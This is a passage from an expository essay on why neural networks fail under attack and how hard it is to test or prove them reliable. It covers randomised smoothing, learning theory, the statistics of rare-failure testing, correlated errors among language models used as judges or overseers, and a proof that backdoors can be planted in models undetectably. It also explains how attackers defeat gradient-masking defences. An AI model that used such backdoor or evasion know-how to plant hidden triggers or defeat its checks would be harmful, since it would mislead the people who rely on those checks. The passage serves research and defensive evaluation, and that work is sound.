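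Many of these defences made the gradient useless without removing the harmful inputs. Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels. A slight change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so every slope is zero and a standard attack stops. The attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes, then test the resulting image on the real system. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the slopes over many runs. The attacker can also use a surrogate's slopes instead of the target's. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had looked safe for a similar reason.

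Researchers kept breaking published defences well after 2018. Bastounis and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Carlini broke a defence called SABRE by fixing one line of its code. Published defences for language models have also been broken. *Auto-ART* tries to catch weak defences early by checking for signs of misleading gradients before it measures robustness, and by testing models under several norms.

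### Proof in place of testing

Certified robustness avoids this cycle by proving that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the model's decision. Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a bound on how much its output can change, but this bound is usually far too pessimistic for deep networks. Randomised smoothing works with large networks because it uses only the network's outputs.

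The method adds random noise to every value of the image, with standard deviation σ, and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and answers with the class that comes up most often. If that class comes up with probability p, and p is more than one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left.

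The formula describes the worst case, in which p falls as fast as possible as the attacker moves the image. The noisy copies form a round cloud, and no boundary makes p fall faster than a flat one at right angles to the attacker's movement. With such a boundary, a share p of the cloud lies on the correct side, so the centre is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary. The majority changes only when the centre reaches the boundary, so the attacker must move the image by σΦ⁻¹(p).

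With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. An attacker who spreads a change of this length evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image can move each value by only 0.003, or about three quarters of a brightness step. The proof therefore doesn't cover even a one-step change to every value. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the same radius allows about five steps per value. Covering eight steps per value on the larger image with the same p would require a σ of about 5.2, which is five times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything through that much noise.

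The developer also has to estimate p by running the classifier. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the developer needs nearly 700 runs for one image, all giving the same answer. So the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and every decision takes far more computation. Heavy noise also hides detail, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

Above all, the guarantee covers only specified changes. Turning a patch of 3 by 3 pixels from black to white is a change of length 5.2, so even a small sticker is outside the radius. A slight rotation, a sideways shift or snow on a road sign can also exceed the radius, though none of these would trouble a person. The proof also shows only that changes within the radius won't alter the model's answer, which may have been wrong to begin with.

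Some proofs can cover larger changes by using known structure in the data. Pal and colleagues assume that each class lies close to a flat surface with few dimensions, and their method certifies regions whose shape follows the training images. On MNIST, this method and randomised smoothing each cover some changes that the other doesn't. Photographs of road signs don't lie on such simple surfaces, so extending the method to them would first require a good description of their structure.

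## How much of deep learning's behaviour can mathematics explain?

A certificate from randomised smoothing covers one picture and one size of change, and the developer can compute it only after training the classifier. A theory of deep learning would let the developer work out before training, from the plan for a network, how the finished network will behave. Nobody has such a theory for the networks people use, although nothing about the training process is secret.

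### Known equations, unknown results

Apart from the random starting weights, four things determine a training run: the architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rule. The simplest learning rule is

new θ = θ − η · ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and every gradient along the way. Few other sciences have such complete access to what they study.

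In their view, the obstacle is complexity. Millions or billions of weights affect one another through nonlinear functions, and the data have no simple mathematical description. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes images of dogs from images of cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it.

A developer can always run the equation and look at the result, but that is an experiment. There is no way to predict from the four ingredients alone how accurate the network will be, which patterns it will rely on and where it will fail. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) lists adversarial examples among the main reasons nobody can say in advance when a network will stay reliable. There isn't even a generally reliable test of whether a new input is too different from the training data.

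### Networks that memorise random labels

Even success on ordinary inputs is hard to explain. Statisticians had long had an account of why a model that fits its training data also does well on new data, which is that it had few ways to fit the data by luck. Suppose training chooses among N possible classifiers, using n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(ln(N/p) / 2n).

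With p = 0.01, the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and 2 to the power 1,000 possible classifiers, the last term is 0.084, so the error on new pictures is at most 8.4 percentage points higher than on the training pictures. But a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power 53 million possible settings, which makes the last term about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

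Training may choose from only a small fraction of those settings. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label and trained a network of about that size in the usual way.

| Training labels | Weight decay and random cropping | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
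|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 100% | 89% |
| Correct | No | 100% | 86% |
| Random | No | 100% | 10% |

The network took only a little longer to memorise 50,000 meaningless labels than to learn the real ones. So the set of classifiers that training can reach is large enough to contain one for more or less any labelling of the pictures. The second and third rows differ only in their labels. They have the same architecture, training method and perfect score on the training pictures, so a guarantee based only on those three things must hold for both rows and can't promise anything better than guessing.

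The classical account still fails when it includes the usual precautions against memorising, because switching them off lowered accuracy by only about three points. An explanation has to take into account the data and which of the many perfect fits gradient descent tends to find. According to Nguyen, later work on implicit bias and on very large networks provides part of the answer. Most researchers now believe that training tends to produce simple functions, but Simon and colleagues list the meaning of "simple" here as an open problem.

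### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a speech at the field's leading conference. Rahimi was accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper written with Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the random-label study. Alchemists advanced metalworking, dyeing and glassmaking, but they also thought they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi could accept alchemy-like methods for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. One of Rahimi's examples was a network whose training collapsed after someone changed how the software rounded numbers.

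Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers had often built things before anyone could explain them, as they did when they built the steam engine before thermodynamics was developed. He also recalled that researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, partly because the theory was missing.

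Neither of them thought a theory already existed, so they were arguing about what to do in the meantime. Nguyen asks why nobody calls medicine alchemy, when doctors also use treatments they only partly understand. One difference is that biologists can usually assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell. If a network misreads a sign, the cause may lie in single neurons, in how layers interact, in the training algorithm or in the data, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which. They still disagree, for example, about why adversarial examples transfer. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, describe building large models as "more alchemy than science".

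### What theory can already predict

Simon and thirteen colleagues argued in April 2026 that a theory of deep learning is on its way. They call it learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe motion. They give five lines of evidence, each with at least one result that experiments confirm.

Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If you remove the ReLUs from a deep network, only weighted sums remain. This deep linear network can compute nothing that a single weighted sum can't, but its training is still nonlinear, because the layers multiply one another. In the smallest case, one weight u feeds another weight v, and training should make their product equal a target s. With the loss ½(s − uv)², equal starting weights and very small steps, the product a = uv changes at the rate

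da/dt = 2a(s − a).

It rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches half its target, s, at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), where a₀ is the starting value. If a₀ is 0.001, a strong pattern with s = 4 reaches the halfway point at time 1.04, and a weak one with s = 1 at time 3.45. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that training a larger linear network splits into many separate problems of this kind if the data and starting weights are suitable. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first, and theorists can calculate when it will learn each one. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody can calculate when.

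Another approach is to imagine a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer, much as physicists treat a gas as a whole instead of following each molecule. Such a network can learn in two different ways, which small networks also show. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the 200 neurons moved a long way during training and gathered around the directions of the other network's three. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons hardly moved, but the loss still fell because a tiny movement was now enough to change the output. Theorists call this second kind of learning "lazy", and they can predict quite accurately how well a lazy network will do on new data. But a lazy network keeps almost the same internal features it started with, so to predict which non-robust features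 a classifier will pick up, theorists would need to understand the first kind of learning, in which the neurons move a long way.

The third line consists of simple laws that researchers found by measuring. The best known are scaling laws, by which the loss on new data falls as a power of the computing used in training:

loss ≈ A / C^α.

With α = 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the remaining loss by 11%. Developers use such laws to estimate a large model's loss before they pay to train it. No one can yet derive α from the data and the architecture.

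Theorists understand another of these laws better. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, each step halves the distance and switches sides. With λ = 25, each step makes the distance one and a half times as large, so training should diverge. The threshold is λ = 2/η. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature climbs to about 2/η and then stays there, because the loss isn't exactly a parabola and the difference pushes the weights back towards flatter regions. This result is precise and rather surprising, but it describes the effect of changing the weights, not the input, which is what an attacker changes.

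The fourth line has been the most useful to engineers. A developer would like to try out learning rates on a small network and use the best one in a large network, but the best rate usually falls as the layers get wider. This follows from the same arithmetic that makes adversarial examples work. Suppose each step moves every weight by about η, in the direction that helps. A neuron with n inputs then changes its sum by an amount that grows with η · n. If a layer is 16 times as wide, the same learning rate has 16 times the effect, so the developer has to divide the rate by 16. A scheme called μP applies corrections of this kind throughout the network. In experiments with language models of different widths, the best setting stayed nearly the same under μP. The theory strictly covers only very wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well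 at practical sizes.

Finally, networks built in different ways often end up alike. The clearest case is diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Given the same noise, convolutional and transformer versions produced nearly identical images. This suggests that architectural details matter less than one might think, at least on the inputs the models normally receive. The similarity may not extend to adversarial images, since the plain attack made with ResNet-50 rarely fooled the transformer ViT. How similar two networks' internal representations appear also depends a good deal on which measure of similarity researchers choose.

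### What is it good for?

This work has few practical uses, and most of it explains things that engineers had already noticed. μP is the main exception, though one could arrive at most of it through a short argument like the one about wide layers, or by trial and error. Simon and colleagues also mention better training algorithms and methods for tracing a model's answers to its training data, but they accept that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

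Learning mechanics also isn't meant to show what a particular network has learned. An inspector couldn't use it to find out whether a sign classifier relies on the letters or the colour red. Simon and colleagues compare their subject to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and they expect the three to support one another. That's reasonable, but physics didn't make human psychology predictable. They make a good case that there will be a theory of some important parts of deep learning, but a weaker case that it will be broad enough to justify their paper's title.

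Much of what mathematics leaves unexplained may concern the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every combination of each year's public data and each year's public training recipe, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These were small training runs, judged mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the exact ratio may not hold for large models. Still, the data seems to have mattered more than the recipe, and the equations describe only the recipe.

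### When a trend breaks

A law that researchers have only measured can also stop holding without warning. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in the first and longest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast that extended the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

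This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, data and size within one family of models, while METR's line relates it to the date. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of delayed research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Part of the break may not be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have caused a problem. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, but notes that the sample of code is small.

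Whichever explanation is right, nobody could tell from the trend line when it would fail, because nobody had derived it from more basic principles. An engineer who knows why a law holds can check whether the reason still applies.

Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. Developers also do much of their work on refusals and resistance to attack after pretraining, so even a perfect law for this loss would give little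 information about jailbreaks.

### A good average can hide the worst case

Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics aims at accurate average-case predictions, not rigorous worst-case bounds. This is sensible for most of science, but it is a serious limitation for crafted inputs, because an attacker needs only one failure and rare failures hardly change an average. Suppose that once in a million tokens a language model gives the correct token almost no chance, for a loss of 20. This adds 0.00002 to the average loss, about a thousandth of the yearly fall that METR measured before 2026. A theory could predict the average loss to four decimal places and be just as accurate whether or not the failure existed.

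A network with higher average accuracy can be less reliable under attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training gave better accuracy on unaltered pictures than adversarial training did, but zero accuracy under attack. Anyone choosing between the two networks with a theory that predicted only accuracy on unaltered pictures would therefore pick the one that got every attacked picture wrong.

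The pressure of a gas is predictable because its molecules move more or less independently, so their individual differences cancel out. Sensor noise in a picture cancels out in the same way, but an attacker changes every value so as to push the model's output in the same direction, which the average-case argument assumes won't happen.

An average-case theory can still apply to attacks, because robust accuracy is itself an average, the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly even after the worst change to each one. Theorists have already calculated how fragile a typical trained network is in a few artificial settings, including the clustered data of Frei and colleagues. In principle, learning mechanics could extend such results to photographs and predict, for example, that a planned classifier will resist attack on 60% of them. That would be valuable, but learning mechanics could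 achieve its own aims and still leave the developer unable to say which inputs will fail.

### Can researchers look inside instead?

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the finished network. Researchers try to identify its features and the circuits, or groups of connected neurons, that combine them into an answer. Because they study one particular network, they can ask the inspector's question about letters and the colour red. Nguyen mentions practical uses such as correcting a fact a model has stored, steering its behaviour and diagnosing why it makes things up.

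So far, however, the field depends more on human judgement than on measurement. It also relies on assumptions that nobody has fully justified, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity and that only a few features matter for any one input. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will show when these assumptions hold. Nguyen adds that several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that researchers usually propose them afterwards. Some of what a network does may have no short description that people can understand.

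Crafted inputs make a network's behaviour harder to explain. Suppose researchers find a circuit that detects octagons and check it on 10,000 photographs of signs. The check shows how the circuit behaves on average, but an attacker will look for a picture on which it behaves differently, perhaps one that combines features that never occur together in photographs. Work on superposition comes closest to explaining such inputs, because it predicts attacks from a network's internal geometry, but its predictions were poor for image classifiers with a wider last layer.

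Interpretability is therefore better at explaining known failures than at identifying unknown ones. Explaining a failure is still useful, because a developer who knows the mechanism behind it can search for others like it.

### Could AI find the theory?

AI systems now prove important new theorems, so they might supply the explanations that human theorists have not. But the best-known AI proofs of 2026 are in other areas of mathematics, and none of them explains how neural networks learn or why they fail. Those proofs answered questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly, and much of deep learning theory still lacks such exact questions. Several of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list are about finding the right definition: what a feature is, which kind of simplicity training tends to produce, and how to tell whether two networks represent things in the same way.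 A computer can check a proof about an idealised network, but someone still has to find out whether photographs satisfy its assumptions, which was the weak point of the inevitability theorems.

Simon and colleagues expect people working with AI to solve the problem, and think it unlikely that AI will suddenly solve it alone. They wrote this in April 2026, and AI has improved quickly since, so this forecast deserves less weight than the rest of their argument. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. Better algorithms could easily widen the gap between what networks do and what anyone can explain.

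### What a theory of failures would have to predict

A theory of failures would have to start from the architecture, the data and the training settings, and make its predictions before anyone attacks the finished model. It would need to predict:

- The robust accuracy for every perturbation budget and norm, as a number that an experiment could contradict. "Ordinary training gives fragile networks" is too vague to test.
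- Which inputs fail, and how large a change each one needs. If the only way to get the answer is to search for it with the model's gradients, the theory has added nothing to the attack.
- Which wrong answer the model will give. Reading "stop" as "yield" and reading it as "speed limit 80" are very different failures for a driver.
- Which other models the same input will fool, including models that nobody has trained yet. The theory should explain why one attack made with ResNet-50 rarely fools ViT and another usually does.
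- What a defence will achieve against attackers who know about it and adapt, since so many defences have passed only the tests their designers chose.
- Failures that involve no small change to an ordinary input, such as the rings of stones that beat KataGo or an instruction hidden in an email. Here the theory would first have to define the set of inputs that it covers.
- The conditions under which its own predictions stop being reliable, so that a developer who changes the data or the training method knows when to stop using them.

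## What can testing show about a model no one can fully explain?

Since no theory predicts a network's failures, developers run the finished model and count its mistakes. This works well when mistakes are common. Rare failures are harder to detect, because a model that fails once in a million inputs can get through a long test without a mistake, just as a perfect model would.

### Three divided by the number of trials

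Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that the model gets through all of them without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that still fits a clean run reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty runs of n trials would be clean, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

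Each failure during the test increases the number of trials needed. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a tester who sees one failure needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

### What the road records show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70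 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance in RAND's example. According to the company's figures, human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, luck may have helped, but the 95% upper limit for three events is 7.8, still less than a seventh of 58.

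The record is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of no deaths. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be only just enough to show that the fleet was safer. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

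Waymo calculated these results itself, though from crash reports that it must file with the government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using older data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which they had to judge from written descriptions. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for people. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

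Kalra and Paddock warned that no company could test self-driving cars on the road for enough miles to prove them safe before putting them on sale. That still looks right, because although the evidence on serious injuries is now strong, most of it comes from cars that were already carrying passengers.

### Once in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers met the same problem earlier. A common target for a flight control system is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't support such claims. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer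 as programmers fix bugs, still require an impossible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record says about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, and the system then runs for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

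T / (T + t).

With t = T this is one half. A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 10,000, and a one in a thousand chance of failing during a single ten-hour flight. Someone who starts with more confidence in the system will calculate a lower chance of failure, but most of their final confidence then comes from that starting belief and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and thought it too weak to provide the confidence that testing can't.

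### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs, and that the model doesn't change.

Test data often break the first assumption. A car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces a million in a little over nine hours. If the car passed 1,000 signs in that time, the test is closer to 1,000 trials than a million, because two pictures of the same sign taken a thirtieth of a second apart will nearly always get the same answer. The limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

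The third no longer holds once the developer changes the model, so strictly the count should restart from zero after every update. Waymo pools its miles across software releases because splitting them up would leave too few for each one, and it uses other methods to decide whether a new release is ready. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge the company's driving so far, but a fault introduced last week would hardly show in the total.

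The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, likewise limits its results to the vehicles it covered.

Modest differences between testing and use do limited harm. Suppose no input is more than M times as likely in use as it was in testing. Each failing input then adds at most M times as much to the failure rate as before, so

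failure rate in use ≤ M · 3/n.

If some kinds of input become ten times as common in use as they were in testing, three million trials without a failure still guarantee a failure rate below one in 100,000. But an attacker chooses the input. A tester who tries random versions of a small photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, has a chance of about one in 10 to the power 3,780 of picking any particular version on each try. An attacker who has found one version that the model gets wrong can send it every time. That version is then about 10 to the power 3,780 times as common as it was in testing, so the limit on the failure rate is meaningless.

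Suppose, for example, that KataGo had won 10,000 games in a row against strong human players. The rule of three would put its loss rate against such players below 0.03%, and that could well have been true. But that limit would not apply to an opponent who deliberately plays for the ring attack.

### When an attack finds nothing

A tester can also search for weaknesses as an attacker would. Finding one altered stop sign that the classifier misreads proves that a weakness exists, but finding none doesn't prove that there is no weakness, because the search may have been poor.

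A failed search for a weakness is more reassuring the more often the search would have succeeded if the weakness existed. Suppose a tester initially gives a model a 50% chance of having a certain weakness. If the attack finds such weaknesses nine times in ten, a failure lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds them one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47%. Testers can measure how often an attack finds known weaknesses, but not how often it would find undiscovered ones. For example, Claude Opus 5's good results against Gray Swan's older attacker did not indicate how badly it would do against the stronger one.

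Running more trials of one attack doesn't show whether other attacks would work. If an attack fails on 3,000 photographs chosen at random, the tester can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than one photograph in a thousand, but that limit applies only to that attack, used in that way. The 15,000 failed attacks on the program that checked a language model's replies for secrets were not independent random samples of everything an attacker might try, so they don't establish the 0.02% limit that such samples would. The better reason to trust that program is that anyone can read it and see why it works.

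Within the set of inputs it covers, a proof such as a robustness certificate rules out what a failed attack merely makes less likely.

### Separate programs, shared mistakes

If no single program can be tested enough, engineers might combine several. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so two programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs would fail together once in 10 billion.

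Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million tests. The versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent.

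Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes and could explain them without any copying between programmers. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered one problem and doesn't show that a second version is useless, but it does show that multiplying the versions' failure rates isn't justified without evidence that they fail independently.

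Evidence that two programs fail independently is as hard to get as evidence that they are reliable. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't justify assuming independence where extreme reliability is the goal. To check that two programs fail together only once in 10 billion runs, a tester would need to run the pair 30 billion times without a joint failure.

Writing many versions of a program to improve reliability is popular again. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with this because language models have made each version so easy to write. How much reliability it adds depends on whether language models make different mistakes.

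### How often do language models err together?

Suppose two models each err on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If half of one model's errors are also errors of the other, both are wrong on 0.5%, which is 50 times as often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For models with error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their errors,

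both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies it to the two models with 1% error. The middle correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who used the internal activity of 15 language models to read their judgements of true and false statements. Those models erred far more than 1% of the time, so these two rows are only a rough guide.

| Errors of the two models | Correlation | Both wrong |
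|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.01% |
| As between models of different families | 0.26 | 0.27% |
| As between models of one family | 0.36 | 0.37% |
| Half shared | 0.49 | 0.50% |
| All shared | 1 | 1.00% |

A second model loses most of its benefit even when its correlation with the first is quite low. Choosing the second model from a different family recovers little of that benefit. In the experiment, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

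A system that compares two models' answers can raise an alarm when they differ, but it misses the error when both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers to each question would match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

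These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two models are both wrong on 0.5% of questions and give the same answer on 60% of those, comparing their answers misses the errors on 0.3% of all questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, it would miss about 0.003%.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. A more capable pair makes fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers catches a smaller share of them.

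### Larger panels

Adding more models helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

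The number can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many such models join the panel. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. Kohli treated the majority choice of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings. This makes the 51 shared errors less alarming, although the nine votes are no more independent as a result.

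Correlations between pairs of models can also fail to show how a whole group behaves. In this example, two groups of three models, A, B and C, answer four questions. The table lists the models that get each question wrong.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A, B, C | A | B | C |
| Second group | none | A, B | A, C | B, C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlations are identical. But the first group has a question that nobody gets right, and the second doesn't. (A majority vote does worse in the second group, which it fails on three questions out of four.)

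*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures it on 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be faults in the answer key or the automatic marking, since a wrong official answer means that correct solutions are marked wrong. Chen had to replace an earlier marking program because it misread some models' longer answers.

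All of these rates come from questions that nobody chose to make the models fail. An attacker can search for inputs on which every model fails, as with the digits that fooled a vote of five quite different classifiers. A second model still makes that search harder, but its value against an attacker depends on whether the attacker can find an input that fools both models, which we can't tell from how often the two err on ordinary inputs.

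Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for errors that models share. They put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both do so, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. For the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and this method could show that at least 11% were. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

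### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that a model can also have a weakness that no practical number of trials or amount of attacking skill would reveal. In the paper's example, a client pays a company to train a classifier. A dishonest company could return one with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever answer they like by changing an input slightly.

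The first theorem is about a client who can submit inputs and read the answers. The honest and dishonest classifiers give different answers on some inputs, but finding even one of these without the key would amount to breaking a standard kind of cryptography. This holds whatever type of model the company uses. The second theorem is about a client who also has the weights and the training data. This client still can't tell the two classifiers apart, but the proof covers only some simple learning methods, not deep networks in general.

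Both theorems apply only to tests that finish in a reasonable time. A client who could try every possible input would eventually find the backdoor. The theorems also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

No efficient test can distinguish a classifier that resists small changes to its inputs from a backdoored twin that has an adversarial example close to every input, so a test that passes the first will also pass the second. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it adds noise to the inputs instead of testing the classifier, and enough noise can mask the change that triggers the backdoor.

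These theorems show that passing every test its owner could feasibly run does not, in general, guarantee that a model has no hidden weaknesses. But the theorems concern sabotage, and they don't imply that weaknesses from ordinary training are this well hidden. The adversarial examples of ordinary networks are easy to find by following the gradient.

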